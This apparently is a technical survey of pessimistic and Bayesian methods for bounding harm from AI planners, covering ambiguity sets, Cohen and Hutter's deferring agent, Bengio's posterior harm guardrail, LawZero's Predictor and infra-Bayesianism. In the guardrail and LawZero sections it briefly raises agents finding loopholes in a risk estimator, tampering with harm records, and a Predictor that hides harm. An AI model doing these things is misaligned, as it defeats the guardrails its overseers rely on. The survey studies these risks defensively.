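Credible regions still give more protection than a planner needs, because they guarantee a lower bound for every policy and every possible value function. Petrik and Russell's second method, RSVF, protects only the value functions that the planner ends up using. For a given value function, each posterior draw yields an expected next value. RSVF finds a low quantile of these expected values and requires only that the set contain some distribution with an expected next value at or below it. Because the value function and the set depend on each other, RSVF alternates between solving the robust MDP and rebuilding the set to protect the new value function along with the earlier ones, until the solution is safe. This process may never converge, in which case the planner can use the credible region instead.

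With 100 states, 4 actions and 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the L1 ball can lower the expected next value by up to 0.20 of the range of values. If the values were fixed before anyone saw the data, Hoeffding's inequality would need a margin of only 0.07 of that range, because the factor of 2^S disappears.

In a test with one decision and five possible next states, Petrik and Russell aimed for floors that fail 5% of the time. The floors from the L1 balls and the credible regions never failed, so both kinds of set were wider than necessary. The floors from RSVF failed at the intended 5%. In full MDPs none of the three methods produced a failure, which suggests that even RSVF was too cautious there. Petrik and Russell treated any transition missing from the data as impossible, to keep the L1 balls from being even wider. This assumption is reasonable for comparing methods but would be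 a bad one in a safety application because, like the KL ball, it rules out outcomes that have not yet been observed.

### Calibrating on held-out data

In practice, people often tune the radius instead of using the formulas. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set aside a fifth of the data, used the rest to compute a decision for each radius in a range, and kept the radius whose decision did best on that fifth. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeats this with each fifth in turn and averages the chosen radii, gave somewhat better decisions and considerably more reliable bounds, but took five times the computation.

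A radius tuned for average performance can still produce a floor that fails too often. To get a reliable floor, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn drew 50 random resamples of the data and chose the smallest radius at which the predicted worst case held on the left-out records in a target share of resamples, such as 90%. In their simulations, the resulting bounds held noticeably more often than the target.

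Conformal calibration can guarantee how often a model's error falls within the radius without assuming any particular form for the errors or knowing how the model works, so it applies even to opaque neural networks. With 99 held-out cases, the radius is set to the 95th smallest error. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the radius at least 95% of the time.

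*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applied the idea to policies learned from a fixed set of recorded data. It trains several value estimates and is more cautious in states where they disagree, rather than building a ball. Conformal calibration sets how much disagreement counts as large, using a high quantile of the prediction errors on held-out transitions. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2 points, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it extends, which is equally cautious in every state. EDAC, which uses a much heavier ensemble and no conformal step, averaged 92.9.

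It is hard to judge how much of UNIQ's gain comes from the calibration. Removing it cut the score on one task from 59.3 to 16.1, but that comparison used a single training run, and the full method averaged 101.6 on the same task in the main results. Upadhyay also had to choose the strength of a separate penalty for each task, since a setting that scored 77.4 on one task scored 13.7 on another. The paper acknowledges that its quantile is one scale factor for the whole task, with no guarantee for any particular state, and that coverage holds only at the moment of calibration because the value estimates keep changing during training. The method also depends on the ensemble's members disagreeing where their predictions are wrong, which a later section discusses.

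### Errors that past data cannot measure

*A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes data-driven DRO as protection against sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and the process that produced it. Every radius in this section estimated from data measures either that error or the model's error on cases like the recorded ones, so a planner that uses one can still be badly wrong for other reasons.

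Suppose the north road is open with probability 0.8 on dry days and 0.2 on wet days, two-thirds of days are dry, and the courier's model leaves out the weather. Averaged over all days, the probability is 0.6. A 95% interval estimated from the courier's records runs from about 0.50 to 0.70 after 100 trips and from 0.59 to 0.61 after 10,000. In a wet week, however, the true probability is 0.2. More data of the same kind shrinks the ball around 0.6 and excludes 0.2 with greater confidence, because the error is in the model's structure.

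Actions missing from the data cause a different problem. When the model is a table, the L1 formula accounts for them by giving any action with no samples an infinite radius. But a neural network makes a prediction for every action, tried or not, and a radius calibrated on held-out records reflects only what people or older policies did. The planner then searches for plans with unusually high scores, so the cases it produces come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. The maze robot that Liu and colleagues studied had this problem.

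Even a perfectly calibrated radius can fail on the plans the planner selects. Suppose the radius covers the model's error on 95 of 100 candidate plans, and the other five have errors that push their worst-case scores to the top of the list. The planner will always choose one of those five, so it will only carry out plans whose error the radius doesn't cover.

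## Bounding harm with the plausible hypotheses of a Bayesian posterior

The radius formulas for MDPs need recorded transitions from every state and action, including transitions into the disasters the planner is supposed to avoid. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, raise this objection to earlier robust planners. Their agent is a Bayesian planner with a countable list of complete world models, which must include the true one, and it updates the models' probabilities after every step. The models can differ in structure as well as in their numbers. For example, a courier's list could include a model in which the roads depend on the weather, which a ball around a single value of p leaves out.

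### The pessimistic agent

At each step, the agent adds models to a set, starting with the most probable under the posterior, until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose five models have posterior probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. With β = 0.9, the set holds the top three, which add up to 95%, and with β = 0.98, it holds the top four. The agent then follows the max-min policy over this set, in which the 10% model counts as much as the 60% model.

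The agent also has a mentor, a person or a trusted policy that can choose an action on its behalf. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model at random from its posterior, and one model of the mentor's behaviour from a second posterior. Let X be the value of that behaviour in that world, Y the agent's own worst-case value, and Z a fresh positive random number. The agent defers if

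X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter scale values to the same range. The agent defers to the mentor more often when the mentor might do better. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, X is 0.7 and Y is 0.3, the agent defers with probability 20%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of deferring shrinks to zero. Both results hold only in the limit, with no bound on the time needed. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however large β is.

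### Respecting precedent

The main safety result is the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. If an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

Let μ be the true model and E the event, such as a power cut at a hospital. The proof uses another model, μ_E, that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Nobody has to write μ_E down, but the agent's set of models must include it.

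Until E happens, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to everything the agent has observed, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays at its starting value, c. No evidence except E itself can rule out μ_E without also ruling out μ. As explained below, the posterior on the true model seldom falls far below its prior, so the weight of μ_E seldom falls far either.

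The models outside the agent's set have a total weight below 1 − β, so if μ_E alone weighs more than 1 − β, it must be in the set. Any plan that begins by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, Y is zero and the agent defers to the mentor. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E. Because the agent replans at every step, the same argument applies when a plan would cause E later.

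Something unprecedented happens almost constantly, so an agent like this could defer forever. Cohen and Hutter prevent this by assuming that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. When the mentor does something new and the agent still receives a positive reward, that reward refutes the model that predicted zero. They prove that Y is zero only finitely many times.

The same mechanism limits the protection. Once the mentor has caused E and rewards have stayed positive, the theorem no longer protects against the agent causing E again, even if the mentor caused it only once, by mistake, and the rewards didn't reflect the harm.

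The event also has to be simple enough to compute. Cohen and Hutter assume that the list contains every model within some limit on running time and memory, and that checking for E fits within a slightly tighter limit. Otherwise, μ_E may be missing from the list.

### How much pessimism the theorem needs

Let w be the prior probability of the true model. The theorem bounds the probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent by

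(1 − β) / (c × w).

Suppose w is 0.01, c is 0.001 and the designers accept a 5% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01, which is 5 in 10 million. The agent has to take the worst case over models that cover 99.99995% of its posterior.

Experience can improve w but not c, because the evidence never distinguishes μ from μ_E. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raises w from 0.01 to 0.9, 1 − β can be 45 in a million.

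The size of c depends on the prior. One standard prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description. Under that prior, c is about 0.001 if turning μ into μ_E takes ten extra bits, and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if it takes 100. Events that are easy to state in terms the true model already uses may need few extra bits. For complicated events, the required β is so close to 1 that the agent would have to consider practically every model on its list.

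This weakens Cohen and Hutter's informal case for the agent's usefulness. They argue that an agent with β = 0.99 should modestly outperform a human mentor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. But in the example above, the agent can rely only on patterns to which it assigns at most a 5 in 10 million chance of being false.

Computation is another obstacle, because the approximate algorithm in the paper's appendix scores every possible history up to a fixed horizon. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps and there are about 5 × 10³⁹ histories. The algorithm also takes a new minimum over the models at each simulated step, so the model can change partway through a history and the result can be more pessimistic than the definition. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an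 ideal to approximate.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that averages over its posterior instead of taking a minimum. Its hypotheses allow a very low reward, −L, and it can't rule out that an unprecedented event would trigger that reward forever. When its best expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. Unlike the 2020 agent, it has finite-time bounds on its use of the mentor. Over T steps, the expected time spent exploring with the mentor grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, so its share of the total shrinks as T grows. The agent defers to the mentor for safety on only a constant number of steps.

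### Bounding the harm of a single action

A guardrail has a narrower task than a planner because it only checks actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the mathematics of the pessimistic agent to this task. Given the data so far, each hypothesis about the world, called a theory, assigns a probability of harm to each proposed action. The guardrail needs an upper limit on the probability under the true theory.

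They compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data, exactly one of whom is right. A majority vote goes wrong when that person is in the minority. Relying on the member who predicts the most harm never underestimates the danger, but a large committee will nearly always contain someone who predicts disaster. So the guardrail has to consider how plausible each theory is.

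The easier case is data that consist of independent draws from an unchanging source (i.i.d. data, for "independent and identically distributed"). If there are countably many distinct theories and the true one has a positive prior, its posterior probability tends to 1. Write p for a theory's posterior probability and h for the probability of harm it assigns to the action. The guardrail picks the theory k with the highest product p × h and uses h(k) as its estimate. Once the true theory t is also the most probable one,

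p(t) h(k) ≥ p(k) h(k) ≥ p(t) h(t).

The left-hand step holds because t has the highest probability, and the right-hand step because k has the highest product. Dividing by p(t) gives h(k) ≥ h(t), so the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The bound can fail before the true theory has the highest posterior. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 10% and predicts harm with probability 50%, while a false theory has a posterior of 90% and predicts harm with probability 10%. Multiplying each posterior by its harm probability gives 0.05 for the true theory and 0.09 for the false one, so the guardrail uses the false theory's estimate, which is a fifth of the true probability. The theorem guarantees that such failures stop after some number of observations but doesn't give the number. An agent's data also aren't independent draws, because its actions affect what it observes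 next.

### Why the truth keeps its weight

For data of any kind, Bengio and colleagues rely on the fact that 1/p never rises on average if the data come from the true theory, where p is now the posterior probability of that theory.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.8, and each theory starts at 50%. If p is the probability assigned to the fair-coin theory, 1/p starts at 2. Heads lowers p to 0.385 and raises 1/p to 2.6. Tails raises p to 0.714 and lowers 1/p to 1.4. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average value of 1/p after the flip is still 2.

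Let p be the true theory's posterior probability, q(z) the probability it gives the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability of z over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. After observing z, Bayes' rule changes 1/p to m(z)/(p × q(z)). To average this over z, we multiply each value by q(z) and sum. The q(z) cancels, leaving 1/p times the sum of the m(z), which is at most 1. So 1/p never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

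Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01, so 1/p starts at 100, and we stop watching 1/p if it reaches 2,000. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever getting there, its average value on stopping would exceed 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, which is impossible because 1/p never rises on average. The posterior on the truth therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.0005, however long the process runs. In general, the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which this bound is essentially exact, so no better one holds in general. The precedent theorem uses the same argument.

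### The plausible set and its guarantee

To use this fact, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and keep the nth if

pₙ ≥ α × (p₁ + … + pₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. For the posterior of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, setting α to 0.1 keeps the top three. The 10% theory just gets in, because it holds 10.5% of the running total of 95%.

Since the running total never exceeds 1, any theory with a posterior of at least α gets in. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step, and

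true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the set.

This is the basic guarantee of worst-case planning, applied to harm instead of value, except that it holds with probability 1 − δ rather than with certainty. Like that guarantee, it covers every action a search might find, provided the guardrail computes the maximum exactly.

The designers have to set α without knowing which theory is true, so they need a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability. This bound is one divided by the number of theories if the list is finite and the priors are equal, but the designers would have to guess it if the prior covers all computable worlds.

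Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require a set of plausible theories. This bound is the highest product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. If that prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, a theory with a posterior of only 0.001 and a 50% chance of harm raises the bound to 1, where it no longer distinguishes between actions.

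### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem in which the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among several arms, like those of slot machines, without knowing their payouts. This one has ten arms, and the agent knows which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of such features it has, and each pull adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists the same probability.

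If a single reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The experimenters set this level at the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. A pull therefore causes an explosion about 2% of the time on an arm that averages 2, 13% on an arm that averages 3, and 45% on an arm that averages 4. The agent favors arms with higher estimated rewards, and the guardrail removes any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a threshold. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail removes all ten arms.

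The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes. The cheating guardrail is given the true theory, and the averaging guardrail uses the posterior average of the harm probabilities. The product guardrail applies the i.i.d. rule even though these data are not i.i.d., and the plausible-set guardrail uses the maximum harm probability over the set that α defines.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
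|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at low thresholds, frequent at 10% | Generally higher than averaging |
| Averaging | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than cheating |
| Product | Low | Low |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it at a threshold of 10% |
| Plausible set, middling α | Close to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Close to averaging, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
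| Plausible set, α near 0 | Low, even at higher thresholds | Low |

A 10% threshold is unsafe even with perfect knowledge. If every pull had a 10% chance of exploding, about 93% of 25-step episodes would end in death. Keeping the total risk per episode to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per step.

The main difficulty is choosing α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. All 1,024 theories are then in the set at the start, and any one of them is enough to exclude an arm. Before the first pull, a guardrail with a 10% threshold has to remove every arm with three or more of the ten features, because in one theory all ten features add to the reward. That leaves about 5% of arms, although about 53% are actually below the threshold. The averaging guardrail would allow about 38%. In about 57% of episodes, the plausible-set guardrail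 would remove all ten arms and end the episode before the agent acted.

A larger α makes the guardrail usable, but the theorem provides no confidence for any α above 1/1,024, which includes the settings that performed about as well as averaging. When all the theories are equally probable, an α of 0.1 also keeps only ten of the 1,024, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, whereas the pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 would keep 922.

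In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, and the experimenters compared the set's highest harm estimate with the true value. With larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but it was usually too low for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding. The good overall result came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less. A guardrail can therefore pass a test of average coverage even if it usually underestimates the harm of the actions it is meant to stop.

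### Estimating posteriors and finding the cautious theory

With 1,024 theories, a computer can update every posterior probability and check every prediction of harm, but nobody can list all the plausible theories of a hospital or a power grid. Two of the six open problems that Bengio and colleagues name concern this computation.

One proposal for estimating the posterior is amortized inference, which trains a neural network in advance to output posterior probabilities, so that each query at run time is fast. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without more data, so more computing power could make the bounds safer. This is an advantage over methods that need examples of each disaster. However, more computing power only improves the estimate, and can't correct a posterior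 that gives the true theory too little weight.

The guardrail also has to find the most cautious theory in the plausible set before every action. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be much harder than estimating the posterior. In the bandit experiment, a theory that just meets the requirement has a posterior of about 0.00005, so ordinary sampling would produce it about once in 20,000 draws. They propose training a network to sample theories, favoring the ones the guardrail needs. If the search misses the most cautious theory, the estimate of harm can be too low.

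Both approximations bring back the original problem. A system that proposes many actions to a learned guardrail is searching for high scores against a model with errors, much as a planner does. Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and they leave the question open. Their other open problems are excessive caution, theories too large to write out in full, and turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability. (An agent might also tamper with the records of harm, which a later section discusses.)

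### LawZero's guardrail

LawZero, a Montreal organization that Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, is leading the main effort to build something of this kind. It is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, calls for a Bayesian posterior over theories because several explanations usually fit the same data, and a system that settles on one becomes overconfident.

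*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety case for the system's central component, the Predictor, a neural network trained to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its guardrail compares the probability of harm, p, if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a threshold. An increase from 1% to 2%, for example, raises the log-odds by 0.70. This comparison lets the system keep working when harm is fairly likely whatever it does, whereas a fixed limit on the probability of harm would then block everything.

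The Predictor's estimate is an average over the posterior, so this design resembles the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment more than the plausible-set guardrail. The 2026 paper allows safety margins to cover approximation error, but it doesn't take the maximum over plausible theories. If a theory with a posterior of 0.1% predicts certain disaster, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average, whereas in the plausible set it could block the action by itself. Averaging avoids much of the paralysis seen in the bandit experiment, but it loses the protection that a worst case gives against harms predicted only by unlikely theories.

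The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides harm. It bounds the probability of that outcome by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training favors some over others. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates. They expect the second to stay small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a working system.

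Even if its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees safety relative to the posterior, not to the real world. The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it leaves open whether the posterior would reflect the relevant dangers. It also sets requirements for converting raw text into suitable training data but does not supply a finished algorithm for doing so.

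LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. None of the papers on LawZero's research page implements the posterior harm bound, so the bound's main experimental test is still the ten-armed bandit.

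## Guarantees when the true world is missing from the set

The basic guarantee of worst-case planning, the precedent theorem, and the posterior harm bound all assume realizability, which means that the true world is in the planner's hypothesis class (the set of world models it can consider). If the true world is missing, more data can make the planner more confident in a wrong model, and the worst case over the plausible models can leave out a danger that is certain to occur.

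### Independent coins and an alternating sequence

Suppose a machine always alternates between showing tails and heads. The planner's class contains only models in which the flips are independent and come up heads with some fixed probability θ, and its prior over θ is uniform. About 95% of the posterior lies between 0.40 and 0.60 after 100 flips, and between 0.49 and 0.51 after 10,000. The planner becomes almost sure that the coin is fair, even though each flip can be predicted with certainty from the one before.

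Now suppose an action causes harm if the next ten flips alternate, starting with tails. They will alternate this way, so the harm is certain. A coin with heads probability θ gives that run a probability of θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵, which peaks at 1/1,024 when θ = 0.5. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 1% chance of harm would therefore allow this one. Widening the plausible set wouldn't help, because no coin in the class gives the run a higher probability.

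A person looking at the record would spot the pattern within a dozen flips, but applying Bayes' rule won't reveal it, because the rule only compares the models in the class with one another, and in all of them the flips are independent.

### The closest wrong models

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that if the data are independent draws from one distribution, then under mild conditions the posterior concentrates on the models in the class that are closest to the truth, as measured by the truth's KL divergence from each model. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The logarithm of that ratio equals, on average, the difference between the two divergences, so the log odds in favor of the closer model grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations. The alternating flips aren't independent draws, but the posterior still concentrates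 on θ = 0.5, because that coin gives the record a higher probability than any other does.

If several models tie for closest to the true world, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair, but the class contains only two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. With equal priors, the odds in favor of the 0.75 coin are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 flips, there is a 96% chance that one coin has more than 99% of the posterior, but which coin that is keeps changing as the difference between heads and tails drifts. A planner that takes the worst case over 99% of its posterior will usually consider only one of the two wrong models.

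Closeness in this sense depends on how well a model predicts everything, including the harmless events that make up most of what happens. For example, a power station might have a 0.1% chance of failure each day and, independently, a 50% chance that demand rises. Model A is right about demand but puts the chance of failure at 0.01%. Model B is right about failures but puts the chance of rising demand at 55%. The truth's divergence is 0.0014 from Model A and 0.0050 from Model B. If the two models start out equally probable, then after 10,000 days and about ten failures, the posterior on Model B is usually below one in a billion. The worst case over the surviving models then uses Model A's failure rate, which is ten times too low.

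### When the truth is near the set

The basic guarantee weakens gradually if the truth is only slightly outside the set. Suppose some model in the set is within a total variation distance η of the true transition probabilities for every state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon of h, the bound on model error from the section on search gives

V(π, P*) ≥ min over P in 𝒰 of V(π, P) − [ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)η) ].

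At a horizon of 10 and a distance of 0.01, the planner has to lower its floor by 0.83 out of a possible 10. At a horizon of 100 and the same distance, it has to lower the floor by 50 out of a possible 100. For a single decision, the true probability of harm is at most η above the highest probability in the set. If η is 1%, this bound can't show that an action meets a guardrail threshold of 0.1%.

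This correction requires knowing η. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, discuss similar guarantees for learning agents, with an extra loss proportional to the distance between the class and the truth. They object that such bounds typically require the model to be accurate everywhere, whereas realistic approximations fail outside particular regions. A complete failure in a single state again ruins the bound, because it lowers the floor by h − 1.

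Data can also make the distance look much smaller than it is. On the alternating machine, the observed share of heads matches that of a fair coin, but the total variation distance for each next flip is 0.5. To discover this, someone has to suspect that the order of the flips matters.

### What a richer class costs

Adding one model to the set fixes the problem if it is the right one. For example, if the class of coins also includes the alternating sequence, that sequence can start with a prior probability of one in a million and still reach a posterior of about 80% after 20 flips and 99.98% after 30.

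At the other extreme, a class could include every possible sequence of heads and tails, all with equal weight. Each flip would eliminate half of the remaining sequences, but half of those left would always have heads next and half tails, so the planner would never learn anything about future flips. Its worst case would always be whichever result did the most damage. Practical classes fall between these extremes, but each added model that fits the record and predicts disaster can give the planner another reason to reject an action.

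Richer models also need more data. If each flip can depend on the previous k flips, a model has 2ᵏ probabilities to estimate, which is 1,024 when k is 10 and over a million when k is 20.

No class of models can cover every possible world. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* notes that a Bayesian agent can't include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory, and that the standard convergence results hold only if the agent's initial assumptions are true. Appel and Kosoy add that any class containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, since the physical world is far more complex than the agent. The world also contains the agent, so an exact model would have to predict the agent's next action, but the agent could consult the model and do the opposite.

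A rich enough class can sometimes predict well even when the true world is missing from it. Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor, impossible to run on any computer, that gives every computable sequence some prior probability, with more for simpler ones. Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, recounts a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that if every even-numbered coin flip is heads, Solomonoff induction learns to predict those flips even when the odd-numbered ones follow no computable rule, so that the full sequence is missing from its class. They left open whether this still works if the even-numbered flips are heads only with some fixed probability.

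### Models that predict only part of the world

Model B in the power station example predicted failures correctly but lost its weight because it predicted demand incorrectly. A partial model could predict the failures without predicting demand.

*Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Burgess and Cohen, considers models that are active only at some times. For example, a weather model makes a prediction only when the next observation concerns the weather. Burgess and Cohen prove that if the set contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate at the times when that model is active. They also extend the posterior harm bound to those times, again with probability 1 − δ, but have not yet shown that the bound tightens as data accumulate. The planner has no guarantee at times when no accurate model is active. Partial models could let experts build and check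 a model of each domain separately, which would suit the guaranteed safe AI agenda.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A more general approach lets a hypothesis restrict the probabilities without fixing them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing this theory in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The podcast AXRP (2021) presented it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for agents that may be unable to consider their true environment.

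In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis "even-numbered flips are heads" is the set of all distributions over sequences in which flips 2, 4, 6 and so on are heads. This hypothesis is true of the alternating machine, and would still be true if the odd-numbered flips followed a rule too complex for any computer. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since "at least every fourth flip is heads" is also true of the machine.

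The agent has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and takes the worst case only within each one. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the agent looks for

max over π of [ Σᵢ wᵢ × min over P in Cᵢ of V(π, P) ].

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to "even-numbered flips are heads" and 0.1 to "anything can happen". Someone offers a bet that wins 1 point on heads and loses 1 point on tails. On an even-numbered flip, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the agent accepts. On an odd-numbered flip, both hypotheses allow tails, so the bet is worth −1 and the agent declines. A max-min planner with both hypotheses in one ambiguity set would decline every time, because "anything can happen" allows tails on every flip. A Bayesian who had concluded that the coin was fair would value both bets at zero.

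Weighting the models addresses the worst effect of adding alarming ones, because a far-fetched model then counts only in proportion to its weight. Like the averaging in LawZero's guardrail, though, it gives less protection against disasters that are possible only under unlikely models.

### Updating a set of distributions

Updating is harder with sets than with single distributions. Suppose a parcel is in building A with probability 1/3 and otherwise in B or C, with an unknown split between the two. A courier earns 1 point if the parcel is delivered. If it is in C, a colleague will deliver it and the courier still earns the point. A phone call will reveal whether it is in C, and if it isn't, the courier has time to search only one of the other two buildings.

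Before the call, the plan to search B succeeds if the parcel is in B or C, which has probability 2/3 under every model. The plan to search A succeeds with probability 1/3 plus the probability that the parcel is in C, which could be zero. The max-min plan is therefore to search B.

The courier then learns from the call that the parcel isn't in C. If the courier applies Bayes' rule to each model separately, the probability of A now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of B between 0 and 2/3. A now has the better worst case, so the courier abandons the plan, although this was one of the two results the plan had allowed for.

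The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal by keeping a record of the branches that didn't happen. In the version that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implement, each member of the set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant b. It assigns a reward function f the value

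λ E_μ[f] + b.

After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ that agrees with what it observed and adds the expected reward from the discarded part to b. It then rescales the whole set so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 are still worth 0 and 1.

For a model in which C had probability c, the constant becomes c. Searching B is then worth (2/3 − c) + c = 2/3 under every model, while searching A is worth 1/3 + c, which is 1/3 in the worst case, so the courier keeps to the plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the constant is the same for every remaining choice, and the update gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule. The drawback of this consistency is that, with larger sets, the choice between A and B depends partly on what would have happened if the parcel had been in C.

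### Supra-MDPs and regret bounds

A supra-MDP applies the same idea to states and actions. It is an MDP with a credal set of next-state distributions for each state-action pair, and Nature may pick a different member on every visit. Mathematically, this is a rectangular robust MDP. But robust planners usually receive the ambiguity set in advance, often as a ball around a simulator, while an infra-Bayesian agent starts with many candidate supra-MDPs and must learn from experience which ones hold.

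A supra-MDP can be true even though it leaves out most of the world. The courier's estimate of 0.6 for the north road left out the weather and was wrong every day, since the true figure was 0.8 when dry and 0.2 when wet. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 also leaves out the weather, but it contains the true figure every day, even during a wet week, so any floor computed from it holds in the full world. That floor is low, however. The coin toss guarantees 2.37, whereas a courier who checked the weather would earn 3.79.

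*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandits in which each arm has an unknown credal set over outcomes, and on each round Nature picks a distribution from the pulled arm's set. Kosoy defines regret as the max-min value of a true hypothesis times the number of rounds, minus the reward the agent collects. For hypotheses with a linear structure and Z parameters, Kosoy's bound on regret over T rounds grows like Z²√T, ignoring logarithms and some factors that depend on the sets' geometry. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on average regret per round shrinks to zero.

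For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of order

H √(S³AT).

The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so with 10,000 times as many episodes it becomes 464 times as large, compared with 100 times for the new bound. Even so, with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and total reward scaled to at most about 1, bringing the average regret down to 0.1 still takes some 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

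The method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market's forecast when the forecast conflicts with the hypothesis. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor backing a true hypothesis would profit steadily from a market that kept making errors, but its wealth can't exceed the fixed total, so the errors have to stop. With probability 1 − δ, the errors total at most ln(2N/δ) for N hypotheses, which is 17.5 for a million hypotheses and 95% confidence.

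Forecasts can satisfy a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. For example, if the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 satisfies the hypothesis but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

The agent gets at least the max-min value of its most favorable true hypothesis, minus the regret. If the only true hypothesis in its class is "anything can happen", this bound may guarantee nothing. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its √T regret rate.

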